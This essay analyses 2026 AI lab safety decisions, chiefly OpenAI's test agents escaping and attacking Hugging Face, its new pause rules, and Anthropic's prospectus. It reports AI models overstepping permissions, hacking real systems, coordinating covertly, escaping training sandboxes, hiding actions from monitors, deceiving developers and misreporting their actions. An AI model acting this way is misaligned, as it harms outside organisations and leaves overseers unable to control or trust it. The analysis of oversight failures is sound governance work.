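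Later research found that the effect is real but depends on the situation. Fischer and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled studies with more than 7,000 participants and found that people were less likely to help when others were present. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because these are easier to recognize. Philpot and colleagues (2020), in *Would I Be Helped?*, watched security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in during about nine out of ten conflicts, and someone was more likely to step in when more people were there.

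Most of this research concerns strangers, whereas companies assign people to watch for trouble and tell them whom to call. That should reduce diffusion of responsibility, at least when handling a problem is clearly somebody's job. But an organization can have trouble even if every employee feels responsible.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision, it may be hard to say who is responsible for the result. One official may have lacked important information, another may have had no power to change the policy, and a third may have followed reasonable advice. Thompson argued for judging each official by what that person contributed and could reasonably have known, rather than excusing everyone or automatically putting all the blame on the person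 at the top.

At OpenAI, the team in May saw one part of the problem, the on-call staff saw another, and the leaders in July had to decide how to repair a damaged service. On Thompson's view, each group is responsible for a different failure. The on-call staff should answer for continuing a test after they found the message board, but not for the lack of monitoring, which senior managers should have fixed.

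### Which explanation fits best?

Diffusion of responsibility, in which people notice a problem and leave it to others, does not fit most of what is known. Two employees wrote to top executives, and the on-call staff investigated the June alert and made a recommendation. Diffusion of responsibility could explain what happened in May if the team saw the agents misbehaving and assumed another team would report it. The team may instead have reported it without result, or thought it was a minor fault. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the team's messages.

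The best explanation for the dated decisions is structural secrecy, which Vaughan also found at NASA. People at OpenAI had already found the message board, but the leaders in July did not see its importance. According to the technical report, the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety and security incidents. A security team tends to look for stolen passwords and damaged systems, while researchers who study models' behaviour ask why an agent tried to get the passwords. OpenAI would have needed both groups to see that closing one route would not be enough.

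Outsiders had a similar problem with OpenAI's reporting channels. The security researcher Patrick Wardle told the Times that his team reported a serious flaw in ChatGPT through the official programme, but the report reached the right engineers only after he contacted people he knew at the company. This was a different kind of flaw, so it is weak evidence about the agent tests, but it is another case in which OpenAI received a warning that did not reach the people who could act on it.

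There is reason to be cautious about this explanation because it comes largely from OpenAI, and it is less embarrassing for the company to say that leaders did not know than that they knew and were in a hurry. OpenAI's statement also covers only the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, so it doesn't show what other executives had heard.

Production pressure better explains why the tests had so little monitoring. The executives' reply to the two employees is direct evidence of it, which is unusual, since people seldom put in writing that the schedule comes first. Production pressure explains the decision on 27 June less well, because the prototype had no launch date and stopping one evaluation for a few days would probably have done little harm compared with what followed. In late July OpenAI shut down all work with that family of models, and it says the wider repairs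 caused great cost and delays to its research. The on-call staff may have absorbed a general expectation that tests should keep running, but nobody has published evidence of this.

Pressure to keep testing and poor communication made each other worse. The pressure led OpenAI to rely more on staff noticing problems, but poor communication meant that noticing them achieved little. Better monitoring alone might not have been enough, since responders received an alert in June and let the test continue.

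A warning seems to have been lost before the July restart. The executives' reply was closer to a knowing choice, because they had read the employees' concern and went ahead with the tests anyway. They accepted a weakness in monitoring, but there is no evidence that they accepted an attack on another company. Replacing a few OpenAI managers would not have solved the underlying problem, because it was not limited to OpenAI. Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests.

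### New rules for stopping a test

OpenAI promised several changes to how it handles such incidents, though not all of them were a response to this case. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company described the safeguards it announced on 18 August as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", since it was also worried about a more capable model, Astra. But the changes address the main weaknesses in the decisions from May to July.

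The first change is a set of escalation triggers, which are behaviours that staff must report to particular teams. OpenAI's examples are attempts to get past security boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents. Under such a rule, the team in May would not have had to decide whether the message board was important enough to mention, and the on-call staff in June would have had to report their discovery even if they thought the test could continue. The rule addresses structural secrecy well, but a list works best for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and one written a year earlier might well have left out message boards.

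OpenAI also plans to define who makes which decisions during an incident, including who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. This would help with diffusion of responsibility and the problem of many hands, because one person would know that the decision was theirs and others would know whom to tell. The power to approve a restart may be the most important. On 7 July, a person with that power could have asked for evidence that the agents would stay inside the test and that the known holes were closed. OpenAI has not said publicly who will hold these powers, or whether a manager with a launch deadline to meet can overrule those who do.

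The most specific rule concerns the burden of proof. When OpenAI's monitoring raises one of its most severe alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Inconclusive evidence therefore leads to a pause, whereas it helped the case for launching the night before *Challenger* flew.

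OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds something worrying, so if everything works, a run should stop within about an hour. An alert that fast is useful because the agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first commands on one Hugging Face machine to high-level access across several groups of machines.

On 27 June the responders confirmed that the agents' activity was real, so the rule would have required them to pause if it had applied. But it might not have applied, because OpenAI describes it as part of the system that monitors models' reasoning and actions, and the June alert came from a separate network-security tool. The new escalation triggers are supposed to cover security signals too, which should close this gap if OpenAI clearly requires a pause when one is triggered.

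False alarms could weaken the rule over time. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the system raises 20 severe alerts a month, of which one is real, and that staff can clear 80 percent of the false ones within half an hour. They would pause about four harmless runs for every dangerous one. That seems reasonable if a pause loses a few hours of computing and a missed attack loses weeks. But the research team that wants the results also helps judge whether an alert is false, and after several needless pauses it may start to clear doubtful alerts too easily. OpenAI could check for this by having people outside the project review a sample of the dismissed alerts.

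Paging three teams at once also recreates some of the problem Darley and Latané studied, since each team may assume another is dealing with the alert. OpenAI says it is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responded within a short time. Until that system is ready, a test continues unless somebody stops it.

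## OpenAI, September 2026: a delayed model and a paused training programme

In late September 2026, two months after its test agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models because one of them had reached the internet. On 28 September it also said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns about GPT-6.1, and in this case their view prevailed. Training resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

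OpenAI had already slowed down once that summer, and the whole sequence matters for judging how much it gave up:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Slowed work on Astra because the model might be dangerously good at hacking |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| Early September | Launched GPT-6 Astra |
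| Late September | Paused training of its most advanced models |
| 28 September | Announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Resumed training |
| 23 October | Announced that training had resumed |
| Mid-November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

The August slowdown followed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a written policy first published in 2023 that requires extra safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

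### Why GPT-6.1 Astra stayed unreleased

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. That strength seems to have caused the trouble, as OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", she said in a statement quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (95.5 WSB, 2026), an Associated Press story.

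*More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. These faults are worse together, because a user who can't watch an agent work relies on its report to find out whether it overstepped.

The doubters had much stronger evidence than the GPT-4o testers, who had only an impression to set against good numbers. This time OpenAI had tests for the behaviour that worried people, and the new model did worse on them than the old one. The case shows that a measured fault can stop a launch at OpenAI, but it is weak evidence about whether a tester's impression could do the same.

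OpenAI has told the public little about how bad the results were. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the company had not explained what its two categories meant. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to hold the model back, but said nobody outside the company could tell how likely the model was to cause harm.

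Comparing a model with its predecessor is also a worrying standard if OpenAI relies on it alone. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes a report that Britain's AI Security Institute published on the day of OpenAI's announcement. The report covered GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source software. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it had described as real. If each model only has to be as safe as the last one, a bad release lowers the standard for the next, much as NASA's limit on O-ring damage slipped.

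### How training stopped and started again

OpenAI paused training after an agent that was supposed to be cut off from the internet used a configuration error to get limited access and connected to another company's chatbot. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This was an improvement on the restart of 7 July, when nobody had to show that the agents would stay inside the test, although OpenAI decided for itself what would make it confident.

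After the July attack, OpenAI had removed some of the connections that a model in training could use to reach the internet, but had kept others for logging, measuring performance and checking identities. During the September pause, it had teams of agents try to break out. They found weaknesses in almost all of the remaining services, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and communication between tasks that should have been isolated, which was how the July agents had organized themselves.

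OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training with no internet access. It plans to keep access off until it thinks its safeguards are good enough. This is a better precaution than another alert because it doesn't depend on somebody noticing a warning and deciding to act.

Outsiders can confirm that the agents did search for weaknesses, because they found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, and its maintainers have since released corrected versions. There is less evidence that OpenAI's own repairs worked. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several holes in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards,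 but they had not verified this.

The pause lasted less than two weeks, and OpenAI announced it three weeks after training had resumed, too late for anyone outside the company to question the restart before it happened.

### A run with $3 billion spent and $0.5 billion to go

Reinforcement learning runs are expensive, and a company may finish one because it has already paid for most of it. The experiments on escalation suggest that people reason this way. Finishing can also be the right choice, as it can be with a half-built power plant. Whether a company finishes for a good reason or only because of what it has spent affects when a safety review can help.

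Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the company has spent $3 billion on a $3.5 billion training run when it learns that the model will be worth only $1 billion. It should still finish, because the remaining $0.5 billion buys a model worth $1 billion. If the model would be worth only $0.3 billion, finishing it would lose another $0.2 billion. The sunk-cost error would be to finish it anyway because stopping would "waste" the first $3 billion.

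Now add a safety problem. Let *V* be the value of the finished model, *r* the cost still to come, *p* the probability of a serious accident and *C* the harm from it that the company counts. Leaving aside any other use for the money, the company goes ahead if

$$V - r > pC$$

so the highest risk it will accept is (*V* − *r*)/*C*. If the model is worth $4 billion and the company would bear $20 billion of the harm, the limit changes a great deal as the bills are paid:

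| | Before the run | With $0.5 billion to go |
|---|---|---|
| Cost still to come | $3.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Gain from going ahead, ignoring accidents | $0.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Highest acceptable chance of an accident | 2.5% | 17.5% |

A researcher who puts the risk at 10 percent would cancel this run before it began but would not stop it near its end. Nobody has become more reckless or committed the sunk-cost error. Training managers to ignore past spending would therefore not help, because they already ignore it.

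This is why a review before a training run matters more than one at the end. Early reviewers know less, since some dangerous abilities show up only during training. A company therefore still needs later reviews, but it should decide before the run which results would make it stop. A small trial run can also provide some of the evidence before the company has spent most of the money. OpenAI did roughly this in August, when it held back its largest planned run and used smaller ones to study how its models behaved.

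The same arithmetic helps explain why OpenAI could act on doubts about GPT-6.1 so late. OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it did not have to throw the training away. In Carlsmith's terms, *A*, the value of the best alternative, was high. Suppose launching a model now is worth $4 billion to a company, and launching a repaired version in two months is worth $3.8 billion. Launching now gains only $0.2 billion, so if the repair would remove a 1 percent chance of a $20 billion accident, waiting is just as good. A company whose model couldn't be repaired would find it much harder to stop.

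### Money not yet spent but hard to save

Some future costs are nearly as fixed as past ones. An AI company usually rents computing power on long contracts, and if it must pay whether or not it uses the machines, the payment shouldn't affect its decision about a particular run. If $2.8 billion of the run's $3.5 billion cost is for computing power the company is already committed to buying, stopping before the run begins would save only $0.7 billion, and the highest acceptable risk would rise from 2.5 to 16.5 percent. The early review would then be almost as weak as the late one. To have its full effect, it would have to happen before the company signed the contract.

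These contracts can be very large. In August, Anthropic signed a $10 billion contract for computing power with a cloud start-up, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026).

But a company that pauses training may be able to use its contracted machines to serve paying customers instead. In that case, training on them means giving up revenue, even though the rent is fixed. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of capacity in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. To the extent that the same machines could do both jobs, a training pause cost less than it appeared to. Long contracts would put the most pressure to keep training on a company with more computing capacity than its customers need.

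Investors' expectations are different because a company that disappoints investors may have trouble raising money later. Yicai also gave recent figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. The press learned OpenAI's figures through investors, while Anthropic disclosed its quarterly revenue publicly and its annual revenue rate to investors.

| | Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
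| OpenAI | $6.7 billion, up from $5.7 billion in the first quarter | An operating loss of $12.3 billion, up from $9.3 billion |
| Anthropic | More than $11.5 billion | Revenue running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July |

Some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed that it was growing so much more slowly than Anthropic. OpenAI lost $12.3 billion in three months and depends heavily on investors to keep funding it, which gives it a reason to launch regardless of what it has already spent.

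One delayed model is a small part of that problem. If GPT-6.1 would have raised OpenAI's revenue by 10 percent, a month's delay would have cost about $220 million at the second-quarter rate, less than 2 percent of that quarter's operating loss. Losing customers permanently to a competitor would cost more, and Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

A public launch date is probably the easiest of these commitments to break. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 the day before its annual developer conference. The timing must have been awkward, but the company had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and still had plenty to sell.

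### Meta's Behemoth and Anthropic's delayed run

Meta broke a more public promise in 2025. That April it announced Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 family, while still training it. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model, and that some staff doubted it had advanced enough to justify a launch. In July The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth on its data but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests. Meta did not release it that year.

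Meta didn't launch Behemoth, even though it had spent heavily on the model and announced it publicly. Safety seems to have had nothing to do with the decision. Past spending and a public announcement therefore don't make a launch inevitable, at least when the product is disappointing. In Carlsmith's model, *G*, the benefit if the system behaves well, was too small. The case doesn't show that Meta would hold back an excellent but dangerous model.

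Anthropic's example is more relevant to the question, but much less is known about it. Its spokesperson told Mills in November that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. An early delay fits the arithmetic well, since most of the cost was probably still avoidable. But the claim comes only from Anthropic, which made it while answering questions about its employees' fears. The length and cost of the delay are not public. In February, Anthropic had also weakened an earlier promise to pause development, according to Axios. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

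| Halt | Stated reason | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause, September 2026 | An agent reached the internet | Intense outside attention after a series of incidents |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeding its permissions and misreporting its actions | These faults also make a worse product; a White House meeting was a day away |
| Behemoth | Weak performance | Nothing suggests that safety mattered |
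| Anthropic's delayed run | Security | Too little is public to say |

Safety and quality are hard to separate for GPT-6.1, because customers don't want an agent that goes beyond its instructions and then gives a false account of what it did. The model resembles Carlsmith's robot that kills the cat, whose fault is so obvious that ordinary commercial sense would stop its sale. GPT-6.1's faults were less blatant, and OpenAI expected the model to be a major improvement, so delaying it still meant giving up something valuable. But GPT-6.1 failed two tests, and Carlsmith's argument is mainly about systems that pass theirs.

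### Were the halts mostly for show?

Sceptics have a reasonable case, because OpenAI was under heavy pressure when it stopped. Former researchers had issued public warnings, employees had resigned, and OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without permission. It announced the GPT-6.1 decision the day before its president was due at the White House with other AI executives. The earlier pause, in August, did not delay the next product. The chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out within about five weeks of the announced slowdown. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* had warned that commercial pressure might cut the pause short.

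Yicai quotes commenters who suspected a marketing stunt, or who feared that "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. The second suspicion is hard to dismiss in general, since outsiders see the same silence in either case. But it fits GPT-6.1 poorly, because a company hiding a weak model would be unlikely to say that the model deceives people.

Another problem with the marketing theory is that investors did not seem to like the news. Jackson points to signs that they were responding badly to talk of safety concerns, and OpenAI would have known this before its announcement. Jackson gives the company a fair amount of credit for the decision but argues that no private company should be the one to make it.

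A short pause is weak evidence of bad faith. If a repair takes a week, the pause should last a week, and prolonging it needlessly would make the next one harder to get. It matters more whether the repair worked. For training, the offline rule is a specific change that would have blocked the original fault. For the model, the evidence needed is how GPT-6.2 Astra did on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 failed, and on new ones, because, as Barez noted, a developer can train a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem without removing the cause.

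The timing supports the sceptics more. OpenAI kept its tests running in June and July, when few people outside knew anything was wrong, and stopped in September, under wide public attention. By then it also had better monitoring, clearer test results and the experience of what happened when it carried on, so it may have learned from the earlier tests. Both explanations may be true, since companies often learn fastest from embarrassment. But if OpenAI stopped mainly because of outside attention, it may be less likely to stop when only its staff can see a model's faults, particularly if nobody plans to sell the model. Cancelling a public launch does not by itself stop employees from using a model, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats use inside the company as a separate stage, with its own alignment tests and close monitoring.

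## Anthropic's share prospectus, October 2026: extinction named as a business risk

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must publish a prospectus that tells investors what could go wrong. Anthropic's draft prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, listed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the things that could hurt its business. An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion from investors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, and Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, gives its value at its November debut as $1.5 trillion.

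In most of the older cases, it is hard to show that the people in charge believed the warnings. Anthropic's leaders put the warning in writing themselves and kept building AI systems. This suggests a knowing choice, but a prospectus is a legal document, so it is weaker evidence of what its writers believe than it seems.

### What Anthropic told investors

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the central sentence, in which Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could endanger humanity if developers and users did not take proper precautions. Anthropic did not say there how likely this was or whether its leaders agreed. Newsletter writer Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing, that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the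 passive voice. Mowshowitz thinks the company was trying to sound normal and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

Anthropic was more specific about how safety work could fall behind. It warned that its models might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, and that AI agents might work too fast for human reviewers to follow, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. It also disclosed that four of its models had got into other organizations' real systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

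The warnings about Anthropic's own research are more worrying. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's models do a growing share of its research, including its safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could undermine the work meant to control later ones. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, and Anthropic said that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". In Carlsmith's terms, estimates of *p* could become less reliable just as the systems become more dangerous. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic added a week later that it might "imminently" reach the point that its safety policy defines as AI having dramatically accelerated progress.

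Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does. The business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, fears this development most. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He thought the risk from current models was low but worried about what they might help to build.

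Anthropic has accepted some setbacks to its business. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that training of a new model was delayed by more than a month. This may be the delay its spokesperson mentioned in November. Anthropic also refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government then told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the company warned investors that the dispute could drive customers away.

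Selling shares makes it harder for Anthropic to delay a release. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* points out that if OpenAI releases a stronger chatbot, analysts may call Anthropic slow and too safe even if it was right to wait. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. In September, before the sale, three sources said it was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently called for the whole industry to slow down.

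### What a risk factor reveals about belief

To protect buyers, American securities law requires a company selling shares to the public to describe the main factors that make the investment risky. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) traces the modern prospectus to the railway manias, after which promoters had to tell investors how they might lose their money. If the prospectus leaves out something important, investors can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sell the shares.

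Lawyers include remote dangers in a prospectus as well as likely ones, because an unnecessary warning adds only a few lines and a missing one could lead to an expensive lawsuit. They would probably have included extinction whether Anthropic's executives put the chance at 0.1 percent or 20 percent, especially since Hubinger and others had discussed it publicly a few weeks before. The warning is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders knew about the argument, but not of how strongly they believed it.

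The State of AI, a website, was only partly right when it argued before the filing that Anthropic had been able to talk about extinction at little risk for years, and that this would change once officers and directors had to sign a legal document. Signing makes it riskier to lie or to leave something out, but a vague warning still carries little risk. The statement in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that people have raised concerns is true whatever the directors think. The filing also carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not passed judgment on its accuracy.

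The length of the warnings doesn't prove much either. Anthropic's risk factors ran to 69,800 words and Meta's to 15,600, but those of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, ran to 50,400. Many of Anthropic's warnings concern mundane matters such as keeping key staff (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

The disclosures about past events are better evidence than the sentence about existential risk. Anthropic said that people had already got around some of its safeguards and that its models had broken into real systems, and the company could be sued if either statement were false. The November addition is also more revealing, because it reports the company's internal estimates.

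### Where the firm stops and where society would

Even a prospectus that described every danger honestly would describe each one as a cost to shareholders. Chakravorti objects that Anthropic counted the losses AI could cause its investors but not the harm its products could do to everyone else. A simple model shows how much this omission matters.

Suppose a launch gains the firm *V*, compared with its best alternative. With probability *p* it also causes a disaster that costs the firm *L* and the rest of society *H*. A firm that cares only about money launches as long as *V* is larger than *pL*, so it stops when *p* reaches

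$$p_{\text{firm}} = \frac{V}{L}$$

Somebody who counted everyone's losses would stop at

$$p_{\text{society}} = \frac{V}{L+H}$$

*H* has no upper limit, but *L* cannot exceed the firm's value, just as Lehman's shareholders could not lose more than their stake. Insurance would not make up the difference, since Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

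The table uses Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value at its debut as the most the company can lose. The other figures are invented, based on a launch worth $15 billion, or 1 percent of that value.

| Disaster | Cost to the firm | Cost to everyone else | The firm stops at | Society would stop at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious accident | $100 billion | $400 billion | 15% | 3% |
| An accident that bankrupts the firm | $1.5 trillion | $13.5 trillion | 1% | 0.1% |
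| Human extinction | $1.5 trillion | $8,000 trillion | 1% | About 1 in 530,000 |

For extinction, the table values eight billion lives at $1 million each and leaves out future generations. American regulators use more than ten times that value per life when they assess safety rules. The firm still stops at 1 percent, because it cannot lose more in an extinction than in a bankruptcy.

The model leaves out the benefits to customers and the public, which can be much larger than a firm's profit. If other people gained ten times as much from the launch as the firm did, society's limit would rise to about 1 in 48,000, which is still hundreds of times stricter than the firm's.

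A high share price makes the firm a little more cautious. If it were worth only $150 billion, it would accept a 10 percent risk for the same $15 billion gain, much as a nearly bankrupt bank has more reason to gamble than a healthy one.

An investor who takes the risk of extinction seriously could still sensibly buy the shares, so the record share sale doesn't show that investors dismiss that risk. Refusing to buy would not make the investor noticeably safer, and no other investment would pay out after an extinction either. For this reason, a share price can reflect the risk of bankruptcy but provides very little information about the risk of extinction.

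### The people in charge would die too

The model includes only the firm's money, but the people who decide whether to launch would die in an extinction, along with their families. Boeing's managers were not aboard the aircraft that crashed, and Lehman's executives had taken out fortunes before the bank failed. Neither distance nor money would protect anyone from extinction. Any leader who expected a launch to kill everyone would therefore have an overwhelming reason to refuse, even without a regulator.

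This argument rules out the crudest version of the amoral calculator, an executive who expects to die and launches anyway for the bonus. It is less reassuring about small risks. Suppose an executive owns 1 percent of the firm in the example, a stake worth $15 billion, and the launch would add $150 million to it. If the executive considered dying ten times as bad as losing the whole stake, they would stop at a risk of roughly 0.1 percent. The real limit may be much lower, because another $150 million means little to somebody that rich. But even an executive who stopped at 1 in 100,000 would accept five times the risk that society should, because a selfish executive counts only their own life, or their family's, while extinction would kill eight billion people.

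Leaders may also think the danger is tiny, as Stockton Rush apparently did when he piloted *Titan*. A risk that builds up over many decisions is particularly easy to underestimate. If a 10 percent risk over a decade were spread evenly over 40 launches, each would carry a risk of about 0.26 percent, or 1 in 380. The risk is probably less evenly spread, given Hubinger's view that current models are fairly safe. In that case, leaders may have approved dozens of harmless launches before the dangerous one, and be as used to approving launches as NASA was to seeing burned O-rings.

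Nobody can measure the probability of extinction well enough to prove an optimist wrong, so anyone who wants a low estimate can find one. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent. When researchers were asked specifically about such an outcome from humanity losing control of AI, the typical answer was 10 percent, even though this is a special case of the first outcome and can't be more likely.

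Large expected benefits can even turn self-preservation into a reason to launch. Anthropic told investors that well-managed AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach. Suppose an executive has a 30 percent chance of dying in the next 20 years and expects advanced AI to halve it. Purely to stay alive, that executive should accept up to an 18 percent chance that the AI kills everyone at once, because

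$$(1-0.18)\times 85\% \approx 70\%$$

This compares launching now with never launching, which is rarely the actual choice. If two more years of safety work would raise the executive's chance of dying from 15 to 17 percent, avoiding the delay would justify a risk of only about 2.4 percent. A healthy 20-year-old has much less to gain from hurrying and would face the same risk.

The most influential reply in practice is probably that somebody else will build the system anyway. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes humanity's passage to very powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". Suppose the chance of disaster is 10 percent if a company launches, and 9 percent if it holds back and its rivals launch instead. A company that stops alone gives up its profit and lowers the risk by only one percentage point. If every company reasons this way, the full 10 percent risk remains.

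The argument is unsound because the rivals' behaviour isn't fixed. Anthropic was considering a new model because OpenAI had launched one, and OpenAI has to watch Anthropic in the same way. Each launch makes the next company's launch more likely, so a company that points to its rivals' haste has partly caused it.

### Do AI leaders knowingly accept the risk?

Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 percent, according to Nolan. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, put it at about 10 to 20 percent in 2024 and said the likely benefits outweighed the danger. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, several months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, declined to give a number on a podcast in 2025 but said the chance was above zero and probably not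 negligible. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta took the opposite view in 2017, when he called talk of AI doomsday irresponsible. If he still thinks so, he could make a terrible mistake about AI without knowingly accepting the risk.

Musk and Amodei seem to knowingly accept the risk of building advanced AI in general. Both gave probabilities of disaster far higher than any airline would be allowed to run, and kept building. Altman and Hassabis come close, but they gave no number, so it is harder to say how much risk they think they are taking. Some of this talk may be marketing, since a dangerous product sounds powerful. But Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, insisted that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone, an awkward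 thing to say while the company was preparing to sell shares. He said it in support of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives.

None of these statements is about a particular launch. No leader has said publicly that a specific model had a serious chance of killing everyone and that the company released it anyway. Leaders usually say that today's models are safe enough and that the danger is still to come, which makes each decision to release look reasonable.

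They also differ from the amoral calculator because they offer a moral reason for going ahead. Their sincerity can be partly tested, since somebody who builds dangerous AI only because rivals would build it anyway should want a limit that binds everyone, even if it means losing their own lead. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause while it prepared to sell shares. This fits a sincere belief in the argument, but a company can also easily call for a pause that nobody expects to happen.

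Because the prospectus lists extinction as a business risk, Anthropic's directors will not be able to claim ignorance of the general danger if one of the company's models ever causes a catastrophe. They could still say that nobody had warned them about that model.

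## Who can stop a launch inside an AI company

A warning about a model reaches a company's directors only if somebody passes it on, and it stops a launch only if somebody with the power to refuse agrees with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published rules for these decisions. Senior management decides whether to launch, and although researchers can object, none of the rules seems to let them delay a launch.

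### What a dissenter needs

The older cases suggest six things that make an objection count:

| What a dissenter needs | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Access to the facts | NASA never learned enough about Boeing's Starliner to judge it confidently |
| A reporting line outside the product team | Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX for the regulator depended on Boeing for pay and promotion |
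| A right to stop or delay | Lehman's chief risk officer argued against a much higher risk limit and lost |
| A written reason for any override | NASA's safety panel could not tell how the agency had decided to waive a thruster requirement |
| Protection from reprisal | OceanGate fired David Lochridge days after he argued for more hull tests |
| An outsider who hears of the dispute | Nobody seems to have told the FAA that a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS |

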